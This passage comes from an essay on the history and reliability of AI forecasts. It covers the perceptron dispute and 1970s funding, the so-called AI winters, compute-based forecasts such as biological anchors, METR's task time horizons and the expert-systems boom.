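The critique could still have done damage before it became a book. In his 1961 survey *Steps toward artificial intelligence*, Minsky wrote that randomly wired networks could probably never recognise "the class of figures having two separated parts". He and Rosenblatt also argued in public at conferences, and people who attended remembered the quarrels as great entertainment.

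Minsky also advised the SRI group on a couple of occasions, and Rosen complained that he "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". When the group later asked ARPA to fund Shakey, it took between a year and a half and two years to get a favorable answer. Rosen said that some of the people they had to persuade disliked perceptrons and knew the group's background.

Olazaran concludes that Minsky's arguments contributed to the crisis of the mid-1960s, and that the book was only the final push. The first claim is difficult to test because the researchers had found many of the same problems themselves, and their machines would have disappointed them even if Minsky had said nothing. Rosenblatt had listed the problems he found in 1962, and the SRI group's 1966 report singled out overlapping figures.

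The interviews also took place more than twenty years after the events, when neural networks were popular again and people on both sides had reputations to protect. They are good evidence that the groups had moved on before 1969, especially where contracts and publications confirm the dates, but weaker evidence of why sponsors refused funding.

The book more plausibly prolonged the downturn than caused it. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks as a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1967 to 1975, recalled "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert. In the 1970s Paul Werbos developed a method similar to backpropagation, the technique that Widrow had lacked, and met considerable resistance when he proposed using it for neural networks. The resulting delay probably harmed the field more than any loss of grant money Rosenblatt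 suffered in 1969.

Even so, the book didn't stop the research. Minsky said that ten years passed without another significant paper on perceptrons. If he meant neural networks in general, he was wrong, because researchers in Europe, Japan and the United States published important work on them throughout the 1970s. Much of it was labelled psychology or neuroscience and done far from the main AI laboratories.

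### Where ARPA's money went

Rosenblatt had never received ARPA money, and SRI got it only for the robot, so sponsors didn't simply move a large budget from neural networks to symbolic AI. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Olazaran cites, estimated that the US Defense Department, mainly through ARPA, provided about 75% of American AI funding for the ten years from 1964. Most of that went to a few centres of symbolic AI, above all MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University.

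According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, ARPA backed well-connected groups such as these centres without formal competitive review and didn't ask them for specific results. Licklider had taught at MIT and worked for a military contractor before he joined ARPA, where he sent MIT a great deal of money. He then went back to MIT to run an ARPA-funded project, and later returned to ARPA. Bold forecasts may also have helped attract funding. An article in Technology's Stories treats Simon and Newell's 1957 predictions as promises that attracted ARPA's interest.

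The favoured laboratories could afford computers, which gave them a second advantage. A researcher with a computer could test an idea by writing a program, while the SRI group had to build its network out of lenses, photocells and magnetic cores. The group didn't get its own computer until June 1964, four years into the Army project. Fleck thought that the cost of computing effectively kept other groups from competing.

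Olazaran argues more broadly that the accepted history of the dispute helped make symbolic AI look like the only serious approach. In 1963 the editors of *Computers and Thought*, the most important early collection of AI papers, left out neural networks because their progress was "barely discernible". In 1976 Newell and Simon counted "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for their theory that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols. According to Haigh's 2023 lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, the leading textbooks had dropped neural networks by the early 1980s.

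This is somewhat circular, because a method with few researchers, little money and no place in the textbooks will produce few results, which then seems to justify leaving it out. If a student in 1980 read that symbolic AI had no rival, that claim partly reflected earlier decisions by editors and sponsors about what to publish and fund.

Olazaran takes the argument further than his evidence allows. He belongs to a school of sociology that treats the winning side's technical superiority as a result of how a controversy ends, never as the cause. But better publicity would not have supplied the training method that Widrow's and Rosen's groups had looked for and failed to find. His account works best as an explanation of how a real but temporary failure led people to reject the whole approach.

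### Did AI as a whole decline?

The supposed winter of the 1970s combines at least three separate events, none of which had much to do with perceptrons.

The earliest was the 1966 report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had sponsored. After the report's bleak verdict on machine translation, US government funding for such projects collapsed, but this affected one application of computers and came three years before *Perceptrons*.

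In reaction to the Vietnam War, members of Congress then limited what the military could pay for, because they worried that it had gained too much influence over universities. Olazaran dates the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970, while Haigh describes a 1973 law aimed at ARPA itself. *Creating the Needed Interface*, a Telepolis article, describes how ARPA moved from basic research towards applications during the 1970s and gave universities a smaller part of its budget. Growth in American science funding had already slowed from about 1965, so researchers in other fields were looking for money too.

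The third event took place in Britain. According to McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, the head of the Science Research Council asked for Lighthill's report to help the council decide on requests for AI funding. Lighthill presented the report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as an independent view of "how AI appears to a lay person after two months" of reading and discussion. McCarthy noted that Lighthill referred to many researchers but not to any specific papers.

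The report may not have been entirely independent. According to Haigh, the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing support from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) says more cautiously that Lighthill received quite a strong steer about what the council expected, though it isn't clear how much this influenced him. It relies on the historian Jon Agar, whose *What is science for?* (2020) uses the affair to study how scientists connect research with practical applications.

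Lighthill was already inclined to favour research with a practical use. He approved of industrial automation, and of computer models that helped psychologists and biologists study the brain. He objected to the more ambitious work meant to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. Olazaran points out that Lighthill gave brain modelling, including work resembling neural networks, as much attention as symbolic AI. His report, which supposedly deepened the AI winter, was therefore fairly favourable to neural networks, the approach *Perceptrons* had supposedly ended.

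The report did serious damage in Britain. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government used it to end support for AI research in all but two universities. Its effect abroad is much less certain. Olazaran connects it with cuts to American robotics, including Shakey, but Haigh finds it unclear whether or how an attack on one controversial laboratory caused an international collapse. Haigh's caution seems right, since the US restrictions came at about the same time and would have caused cuts anyway.

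### More members, fewer blank cheques

Haigh looked for a general decline in the 1970s and didn't find one. The special interest group for AI at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, having grown by an average of roughly 23% a year during what would have been the worst years of the AI winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to the AI group.

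Haigh also counted how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in a large collection of English books. Its use stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which people usually describe as a golden age, and then rose steadily through the 1970s.

Group membership and mentions in books don't measure funding. Anyone curious about AI could join the group, and a book that mentions AI may be attacking it. Haigh calls these counts a first step and suggests also counting students, conference attendance and publications. Still, the group's membership nearly tripled in five years, which would be strange if work in the field were dwindling everywhere.

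Nilsson, who had worked on both Minos and Shakey, later wrote a history that Muehlhauser summarises. In it, he accepted that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report had hurt basic research, but wrote that hopes for useful applications had kept up overall funding from government and industry. He dated AI's "boomtimes" from about 1975.

The cuts at the elite laboratories were real too. The big contracts had gone to only a few institutions, so a slowdown at ARPA hit them hardest. As Haigh points out, their staff and graduates were also the people most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches, so their bad years came to be remembered as bad years for the whole field.

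A field can grow while its best-known laboratories shrink. Suppose three large laboratories employ 100 AI researchers each, and smaller departments employ another 200. If the large laboratories lose a fifth of their staff and the smaller departments triple theirs, the number of researchers rises from 500 to 840. Total spending could still fall, because a researcher with a share of a huge computer costs far more than a lecturer who teaches one AI course.

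Even the elite laboratories didn't all suffer at the same time. The computer scientist Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found it in "explosive growth". When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, because methods that had worked in simple demonstrations didn't seem to work on larger tasks. This technical disappointment came after the year many histories give for the start of the winter.

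### What a funding cut can show

Neural network funding, total AI funding and technical progress therefore need separate records. In the 1970s, money for neural networks was scarce in the main AI centres, but AI as a whole was attracting more people, and Werbos worked out a version of backpropagation, the method that neural networks needed. Calling all this one "winter" and counting it as a failed forecast wrongly treats funding as a measure of technical progress and forecast accuracy.

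A funding cut is some evidence of what sponsors believed. Yovits, Rosenblatt's sponsor at the Office of Naval Research, said the attitude of the time was that the perceptron worked in a simple way but "didn't really have any future". That judgement was badly wrong about the long run but reasonable about the next ten years, and sponsors who want results within a few years may not care about the difference. The ALPAC committee's pessimism about machine translation was similarly right for the short run.

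More money might not have changed much in the 1960s. Yovits thought building a larger perceptron would have been pointless because the technology to do it properly didn't exist. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, the forum version of Liu's essay on the book, argues that in later decades special hardware for neural networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon, while an ordinary computer could run any program by reusing the same small circuit. Funding theory might have been a better investment, since backpropagation is mathematics that somebody could have worked out earlier.

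Sponsors could not easily tell whether a method had stalled temporarily or for good. Denicoff said he had often heard researchers insist that one more year or one more million dollars would have been enough. He believed that any funding programme produces 80% or 90% of its progress within the first few years. Following that rule, he would usually have been right to stop funding a method, but wrong in the case of neural networks.

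Some cuts don't even show what sponsors thought of the research. The Mansfield Amendment restricted projects that lacked a military use, whether or not they were promising. ARPA's earlier generosity wasn't a reliable sign of the research's promise either. Rosen recalled that the Defense Department official who first supported Shakey hoped it would lead to a mechanical spy, an idea Rosen thought foolish.

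## Does growth in computing power make AI progress easier to forecast?

Sponsors in the 1960s couldn't tell how long neural networks would stay stalled, because researchers were waiting for an idea. Armstrong and Sotala call progress that depends on new ideas "insight" and contrast it with "grind", which takes hard work and money. They argue that people predict grind fairly well. Video games often come out late, but seldom ridiculously late, even though making one involves a lot of creative work. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, is the purest example, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a smooth curve.

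Their examples of insight included the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Mathematicians rarely guess when someone will solve such a problem, and any guess would need a very wide margin of error. The arrival of human-level AI could be even harder to predict, because mathematicians knew which statement they had to prove, while nobody could list the insights that AI still needed.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Claude owes much of its ability to years of larger and larger training runs, so adding computing power can evidently produce insight. But that didn't make the date of the proof predictable, since the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected a result like this about 28 years later.

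When progress depends on many insights, its overall pace can be predictable even if no single insight is. Suppose a field has 100 open problems, and each has a 5% chance of being solved in any given year. Nobody can say which will be solved first, but the number solved in the first year will almost always be between one and nine. Armstrong and Sotala similarly argue that the arrival date of AI would be somewhat less uncertain if several different insights could each lead to it, though they wanted good grounds for assuming this.

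### Sixty-seven doublings

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a perceptron the size of the Mark 1, it can be estimated from the wiring. The machine had 512 association units with up to 40 connections each, so adding up all the signals and adjusting the weights took about 22,000 operations per picture. Rosenblatt's simulated perceptron learned to tell left from right after seeing at most 40 squares. If it was about as big as the Mark 1, its training took a little under a million operations.

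Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 operations. Astral Codex Ten cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put growth in the compute available for the largest training runs at 3.6-fold a year. AI companies seldom publish the totals for their newest models, but six years of growth at that rate after GPT-3 would bring the largest runs of 2026 to about 2 × 10^26 operations. That is roughly 200 billion billion times what the perceptron needed, or 67 doublings in 68 years.

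The growth wasn't as even as that average suggests. Training runs began to grow much faster around 2010, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too low. The recent growth has come from cheaper chips, longer training runs and, above all, much higher spending by companies, so it depends on investors as well as engineers.

Epoch's figures imply that better methods let a given number of operations achieve about three times as much each year. Multiplying this rate by the growth rate of compute gives 10.7-fold annual growth in "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for better methods. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which also uses Epoch's data, gives a figure of about 12-fold.

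### What a scaling law predicts

The best evidence that compute makes AI predictable comes from scaling laws. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its error, or "loss", is high when it assigns a low probability to the word that actually comes next. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI showed that this error falls along a smooth curve as models, training data and compute grow.

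If the avoidable part of the error falls by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, 73% of it remains after a thousandfold increase (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). When error falls this regularly, a company can train a few small models, fit a curve to their results, and estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before paying to build it. OpenAI did this successfully for GPT-4, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

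But a scaling law doesn't show which abilities a model will have at a given level of error. For example, a ten-step proof fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right half the time would complete the proof about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it would succeed 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. Someone who looked only at finished proofs would see almost nothing for years and then a sudden breakthrough, although the underlying skill had improved steadily.

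Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* extends a scaling law, which predicts a model's error, to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need. The estimate rests on the idea that a model could do a job such as writing scientific papers if even an ideal judge would need to read a very long stretch of its text to tell it from a person's. Epoch calls the resulting compute requirements "illustrative and highly speculative guesses".

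New uses of compute can also change the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures of ability sped up around 2024, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train these models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest in mathematics and programming. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Forecasters could not have predicted the 2024 acceleration from the trend in models' error at predicting text.

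### Dating AI by the brain

Long before scaling laws, forecasters compared computers with the brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated that matching a human brain would take about ten trillion operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

The hardware arrived early in both cases. In 2003 Virginia Tech linked Apple computers into a machine of that speed for about $5 million, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card for video games was faster, at least in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. Neither machine matched human abilities. Moravec expected human-equivalent machines within about forty years of the book, so that forecast is open until around 2028.

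Armstrong and Sotala use the phrase "Moore's law hence AI" for forecasts that infer AI's arrival from growth in computing power. Such a forecast treats AI as a problem that more work alone will solve, which is valid only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is necessary. They found that forecasters often skipped this step. They count David Waltz's 1988 forecast among the better-made ones because it didn't rest only on a feeling about the date. But Waltz also relied on matching the brain's computing power, and people could have enough hardware without knowing how to program it.

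The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil treated computing, biological evolution and the rest of technology as one accelerating pattern, with Moore's law as a main input. He has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. With three years left, this looks like one of the better forecasts of its kind, since GPT-4.5 fooled most judges in five-minute conversations in 2025. In a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, Kurzweil agreed to a stricter test, in which each judge interviews each candidate for two hours. Passing it still wouldn't show that a machine could do the full range of human intellectual work.

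### What went wrong with biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report was a much more careful forecast of the same kind. It forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train such a system and when somebody would be able to afford them.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* sets out one version of the calculation. A model comparable to a human brain might perform 10^16 operations per second. If each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) accounts for about ten of those operations, the model has 10^15 parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3. Results from earlier machine-learning projects suggested that training it would take *H* × 10^30 operations.

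*H* is the horizon, the number of seconds before the model can learn whether it acted well. The horizon is about one second for someone playing a slot machine and might be ten years for someone starting a company. A one-second horizon requires 10^30 operations, and a one-day horizon (86,400 seconds) requires roughly 10^35. Cotra also worked from other starting points, including all the computation animal brains performed during evolution, and took a weighted average. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the median requirement was 10^35 operations.

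GPT-3 had used 10^23 operations, which left a gap of twelve powers of ten. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra's assumptions implied, the gap closes in about 22 years, around 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, the gap closes in about 12 years, around 2032. Cotra's median date was 2053, later than both, partly because the full model included an eventual slowdown in spending growth.

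Cotra's forecasts of spending growth and the fall in the price of compute were close, but she did not account for training runs getting longer. Her largest error was underestimating how much better methods would help. She expected them to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual improvement was about 200% a year.

That 30% was partly a deliberate reduction. Cotra's main source, a study of image-recognition programs, found that the compute needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, which is an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered the rate because she thought progress on narrow tasks with clear scores would overstate progress towards transformative AI. Later research pointed the other way, finding that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Cotra had said that she had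 researched this part of the model least.

In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox put Epoch's measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a good result for forecasting, since correcting only a couple of inputs produced a date that many people now find plausible.

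That scoring is generous, because 2030 is itself a forecast. The past six years have tested Cotra's growth rates, but not the estimate that 10^35 operations would be enough. Still, the errors fit Armstrong and Sotala's distinction quite well. Cotra accurately predicted the grind of chip prices and spending but missed the progress that depends on new ideas. The errors also all pushed the date later, whereas someone who discounts AI forecasts for optimism would expect errors that pushed it earlier.

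Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now favour. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that her range of dates was too narrow because her model used single numbers for important inputs, such as the rate at which methods improve. Entering a range for each input would have shown how strongly the date depended on the one she knew least about.

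### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Forecasters can extend a trend in what AI can already do instead of guessing how much compute human-level AI requires. The best-known measure of what AI can do comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

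To find a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the model. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results and reads off the task length at which the model's success rate is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not the time it takes to do them. A model with a four-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take people four hours, and may finish the others in minutes.

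The doubling time of horizons has kept shrinking. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was about 110 days by November 2026, and that the best public models had reached horizons of 27 hours. Horizons now grow tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the historical rate.

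Extending the trend has worked fairly well over periods of less than a year. In early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median prediction for the end of the year was 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. About a month later METR estimated 12 hours for a newer model, and Cotra wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, although METR had added harder tasks by then, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

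Predicting a change in the trend was harder. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, also from early 2026, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase the share of compute they spent on reinforcement learning (training by reward). As of November 2026, growth had not slowed.

The choice of doubling time makes a fairly small difference to the forecast. Getting from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, which is nine or ten months at the recent rate and a year and a half at the old one. Getting to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, which would end in autumn 2028 at the recent rate and in mid-2030 at the old one. By comparison, the expert predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied were often fifty years apart.

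Both calculations assume a constant pace, but AI may already be changing it by helping to build newer models. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If that's right, extrapolating at today's pace would give dates that are too late.

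Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress would stay fast for as long as the spending grew, but it wouldn't itself speed up further progress.

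### How good are the measurements?

METR has been open about the weaknesses of its time-horizon estimates. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times in the previous version. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the others would take. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for the next model, Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

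The ranges are so wide because the best models can do most of METR's tasks. When a model completes nearly all of them, the few long tasks it fails largely determine where the curve crosses 50%, and small choices in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

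Adding long tasks to a benchmark is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

In late November, an outside analyst re-ran METR's calculations with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation (ErnestScribbler, 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is just over four months of progress at the current pace, so it would make little difference to a forecast for 2030.

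An error that grows with task length would matter more, because it would distort the trend. For example, if METR happened to recruit more skilled people for its harder tasks, those tasks would appear shorter than they are for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

Others doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites differences that METR itself lists: a computer can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and a single mistake has severe consequences in very few. He also objects that METR relied on a small and biased sample of people. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that the tasks cover only software and that succeeding half the time is a low standard. METR's horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was about 16 hours at 50% success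 but about four hours at 80%.

### Could a computer of 1970 have trained a useful network?

People who dismiss the old forecasts because of compute assume that early researchers lacked powerful enough computers. One way to test this assumption is to work out whether a 1970 computer could have trained a successful neural network from later years.

TD-Gammon is a good candidate. Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed this backgammon program in the early 1990s, and it learned by playing against itself until it was nearly as good as the best human players. Training took about 2 × 10^13 operations. The program generated its own games, so it didn't need a collection of examples, which a laboratory in 1970 would have struggled to assemble.

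The fastest computer on sale in 1970 was the Control Data 7600. It cost about $5 million and ran ordinary programs at around ten million operations a second, with a peak of about 36 million. At ten million a second, training TD-Gammon would have taken 23 days. Its network had fewer than 20,000 weights, which would have fitted into the computer's fast memory of about 65,000 numbers.

If the buyer spread the price over five years of constant use, 23 days would have cost about $63,000, not counting staff and electricity. That is more than the $40,000 or $50,000 the Office of Naval Research could offer Rosenblatt, but ARPA could easily have paid it. The real cost would have been several times higher, since researchers seldom get a new method to work on the first attempt. They would also have had to compete for time with the weapons laboratories and weather centres that bought such machines.

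So in 1970, the main obstacle to building a small but impressive network was the lack of a method. Backpropagation became widely known only in 1986, and it was 1988 when Richard Sutton published the rule that TD-Gammon used to learn from successive positions in a game. The situation was very different for the networks that later changed most people's minds about the field.

| Network | Operations to train it | Time on a Control Data 7600 |
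|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, early 1990s | 2 × 10^13 | 23 days |
| AlexNet, winner of the 2012 image-recognition contest | 5 × 10^17 | About 1,600 years |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 10^23 | About 300 million years |

Even with a complete description of GPT-3, Rosenblatt could not have built it. A description of backpropagation might have produced programs that learned backgammon twenty years earlier, and perhaps programs that read handwritten digits too, since the first networks to do that well were also small. It might also have kept more people working on neural networks through the 1970s. But it would have done little to speed up the arrival of language models, because they needed hardware that did not yet exist.

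Compute and method are also harder to separate than this calculation suggests, because some methods are useful only on large machines. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a change to language models that saves memory. It helps large models a great deal but small ones hardly at all. By contrast, layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network within a useful range, already sped up training on the much smaller networks of 2016. A researcher in 1970 could have discovered that something like layer normalization was useful, but would have had no reason to pursue an idea like multi-query attention.

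The compute argument is therefore partly right about the past. Scarce compute explains why nothing like today's AI could have appeared by 1980, whatever Simon or Minsky had done, but not why neural networks achieved so little in the 1970s. A well-funded laboratory could have trained a useful one then if anybody had known how.

### From compute to human-level ability

Even with a perfect forecast of compute, a forecaster would still have to estimate how much is enough for human-level AI. Cotra based her estimate of 10^35 operations on comparisons with biology, and no experiment has confirmed it. Anyone who assumes that more compute must eventually lead to human-level AI risks the first-step fallacy that Dreyfus criticized.

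Time horizons partly answer this objection because they measure what models can do instead of what went into them. Models have now improved for seven years across many kinds of software task, whereas chess programs in the 1960s had improved at one game. The same general methods have also produced new mathematics. This is much better evidence than the founders had, but the evidence is strongest for work with checkable answers, and human-level AI also requires judgement.

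METR's November update included some tasks of that kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch found something similar when it gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index of benchmark results.

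The largest discrepancy comes from inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, examines the research tasks that staff actually hand to AI. Naam found that agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success, while extrapolating from benchmarks gave lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. He also found that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied.

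OpenAI's own numbers are closer to METR's rate of progress at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Doubling the length of a task therefore lowered success by 10 percentage points in March and 11 in October, while seven months of progress raised it by 23 points on the shorter tasks. That gain is equivalent to about two doublings of task length, or one every three to four months, which is close to METR's rate.

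This rough calculation from four numbers suggests how both accounts could be right. Agents seem to be improving quickly at sometimes completing long tasks, and more slowly at completing short ones reliably. If so, Marcus's complaint about the 50% standard matters a good deal for forecasts, because an employer can't leave someone's whole job to a system that fails half the time.

The gap between benchmarks and real work would have little effect on a forecast if it stayed constant. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or a delay of a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. A widening gap would matter much more. Agents need about nine more doublings to go from 16-minute tasks to tasks that take a working month, at 80% success. They would get there in the summer of 2029 at METR's current pace, and in early 2032 if each doubling took seven months. Even then, someone would have to judge whether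 a machine that reliably does a month of AI research can do the rest of what people do.

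## Could AI funding collapse again, and what would that say about forecasts?

The AI winter that historians agree on began in the late 1980s. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes a two-decade slump that followed a boom in expert systems, which had attracted money from companies and governments.

### Experts turned into rules

To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into if-then rules. A separate program, the inference engine, applied these rules to new cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind the error and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and the best-known promoter of expert systems, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional.

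The most famous example was XCON, which turned customers' requirements into specifications for building computers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its first version had 480 rules. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By the late 1980s the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, according to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. By then AI was an industry worth billions of dollars.

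Governments joined in after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. The United States responded with an industrial research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). DARPA, formerly ARPA, started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. In Britain, the Alvey programme restored funding that the government had cut after the Lighthill report.

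DARPA's programme relied on an early form of the compute argument. According to Haigh, DARPA assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. Speech recognition progressed well, but DARPA abandoned its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle, at the end of 1987. This failure is a reason for caution about present-day forecasts that more compute will solve the remaining problems. The comparison is imperfect, though, because neural networks can use extra computing power to learn more, whereas a faster computer doesn't add knowledge to a set of handwritten rules.

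### A warning about winter

The term "AI winter" comes from researchers who were trying to prevent one. In 1984, near the height of the boom, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel discussion at its annual conference. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published transcript.

Drew McDermott, a Yale professor who chaired the panel, described a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles didn't work, Japan would give up on the Fifth Generation, and every start-up would fail. Large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid mentioning AI. He said that "some" called this the "AI Winter", so the phrase was already in use. It alluded to nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

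McDermott thought this scenario unlikely, but Haigh writes that by the end of the decade it was happening just as described. Not every detail came true on time, however. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, notes that none of the four best-known expert-system companies still exists, but two lasted until larger firms bought them in 1998 and 1999.

Another panellist, Ron Ohlander of DARPA, said government funding was hard to start but likely to continue for a while once started. Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. He said large companies were filling their AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. He expected these groups to disappoint and company presidents to complain to senior defence officials, who would then turn against AI. Schank also admitted that ten years earlier he had told a colleague he could solve certain problems within ten years, and he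 now thought fifty might not be enough.

### Why customers gave up

Companies bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists, but then had to hire other scarce specialists to maintain the systems' rules. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work. Few companies could afford that, especially since the shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages.

The programs were also brittle, giving unreliable answers in cases near or beyond the edge of what their rules covered, and they couldn't learn from their mistakes. Even a good program might not save much work. As Senator points out, a program that diagnosed illnesses didn't help doctors much, because diagnosis is a small part of their job.

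Suppliers had chosen poor products too. Some sold "shells", inference engines without rules, but collecting the rules was the expensive part. Others sold computers designed to run LISP, but cheaper general-purpose workstations soon overtook them.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold academic ideas of disputed usefulness and reached the market through start-ups at about the same time. Companies found relational databases useful, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses by selling them. So a technology could still succeed after early hype if customers could make it work.

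### What the boom had promised

The expert-systems boom provides little evidence about the accuracy of AI timeline forecasts, because most of its promoters weren't predicting human-level AI. Muehlhauser finds the evidence mixed but concludes that promoters mainly promised useful products for narrow tasks. According to a 1984 article in Fortune, the uses in which expert systems would outperform people were "very specialized and very few".

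One exception was Cyc, a project at MCC. Its leader, Doug Lenat, estimated that people would need about 2,000 person-years to write down an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge, after which the program would know enough to learn everything else by reading. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but it has not fulfilled Lenat's vision. His prediction belongs in the record of failed AI forecasts, unlike a company's disappointment with its order-checking software.

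### Today's larger boom

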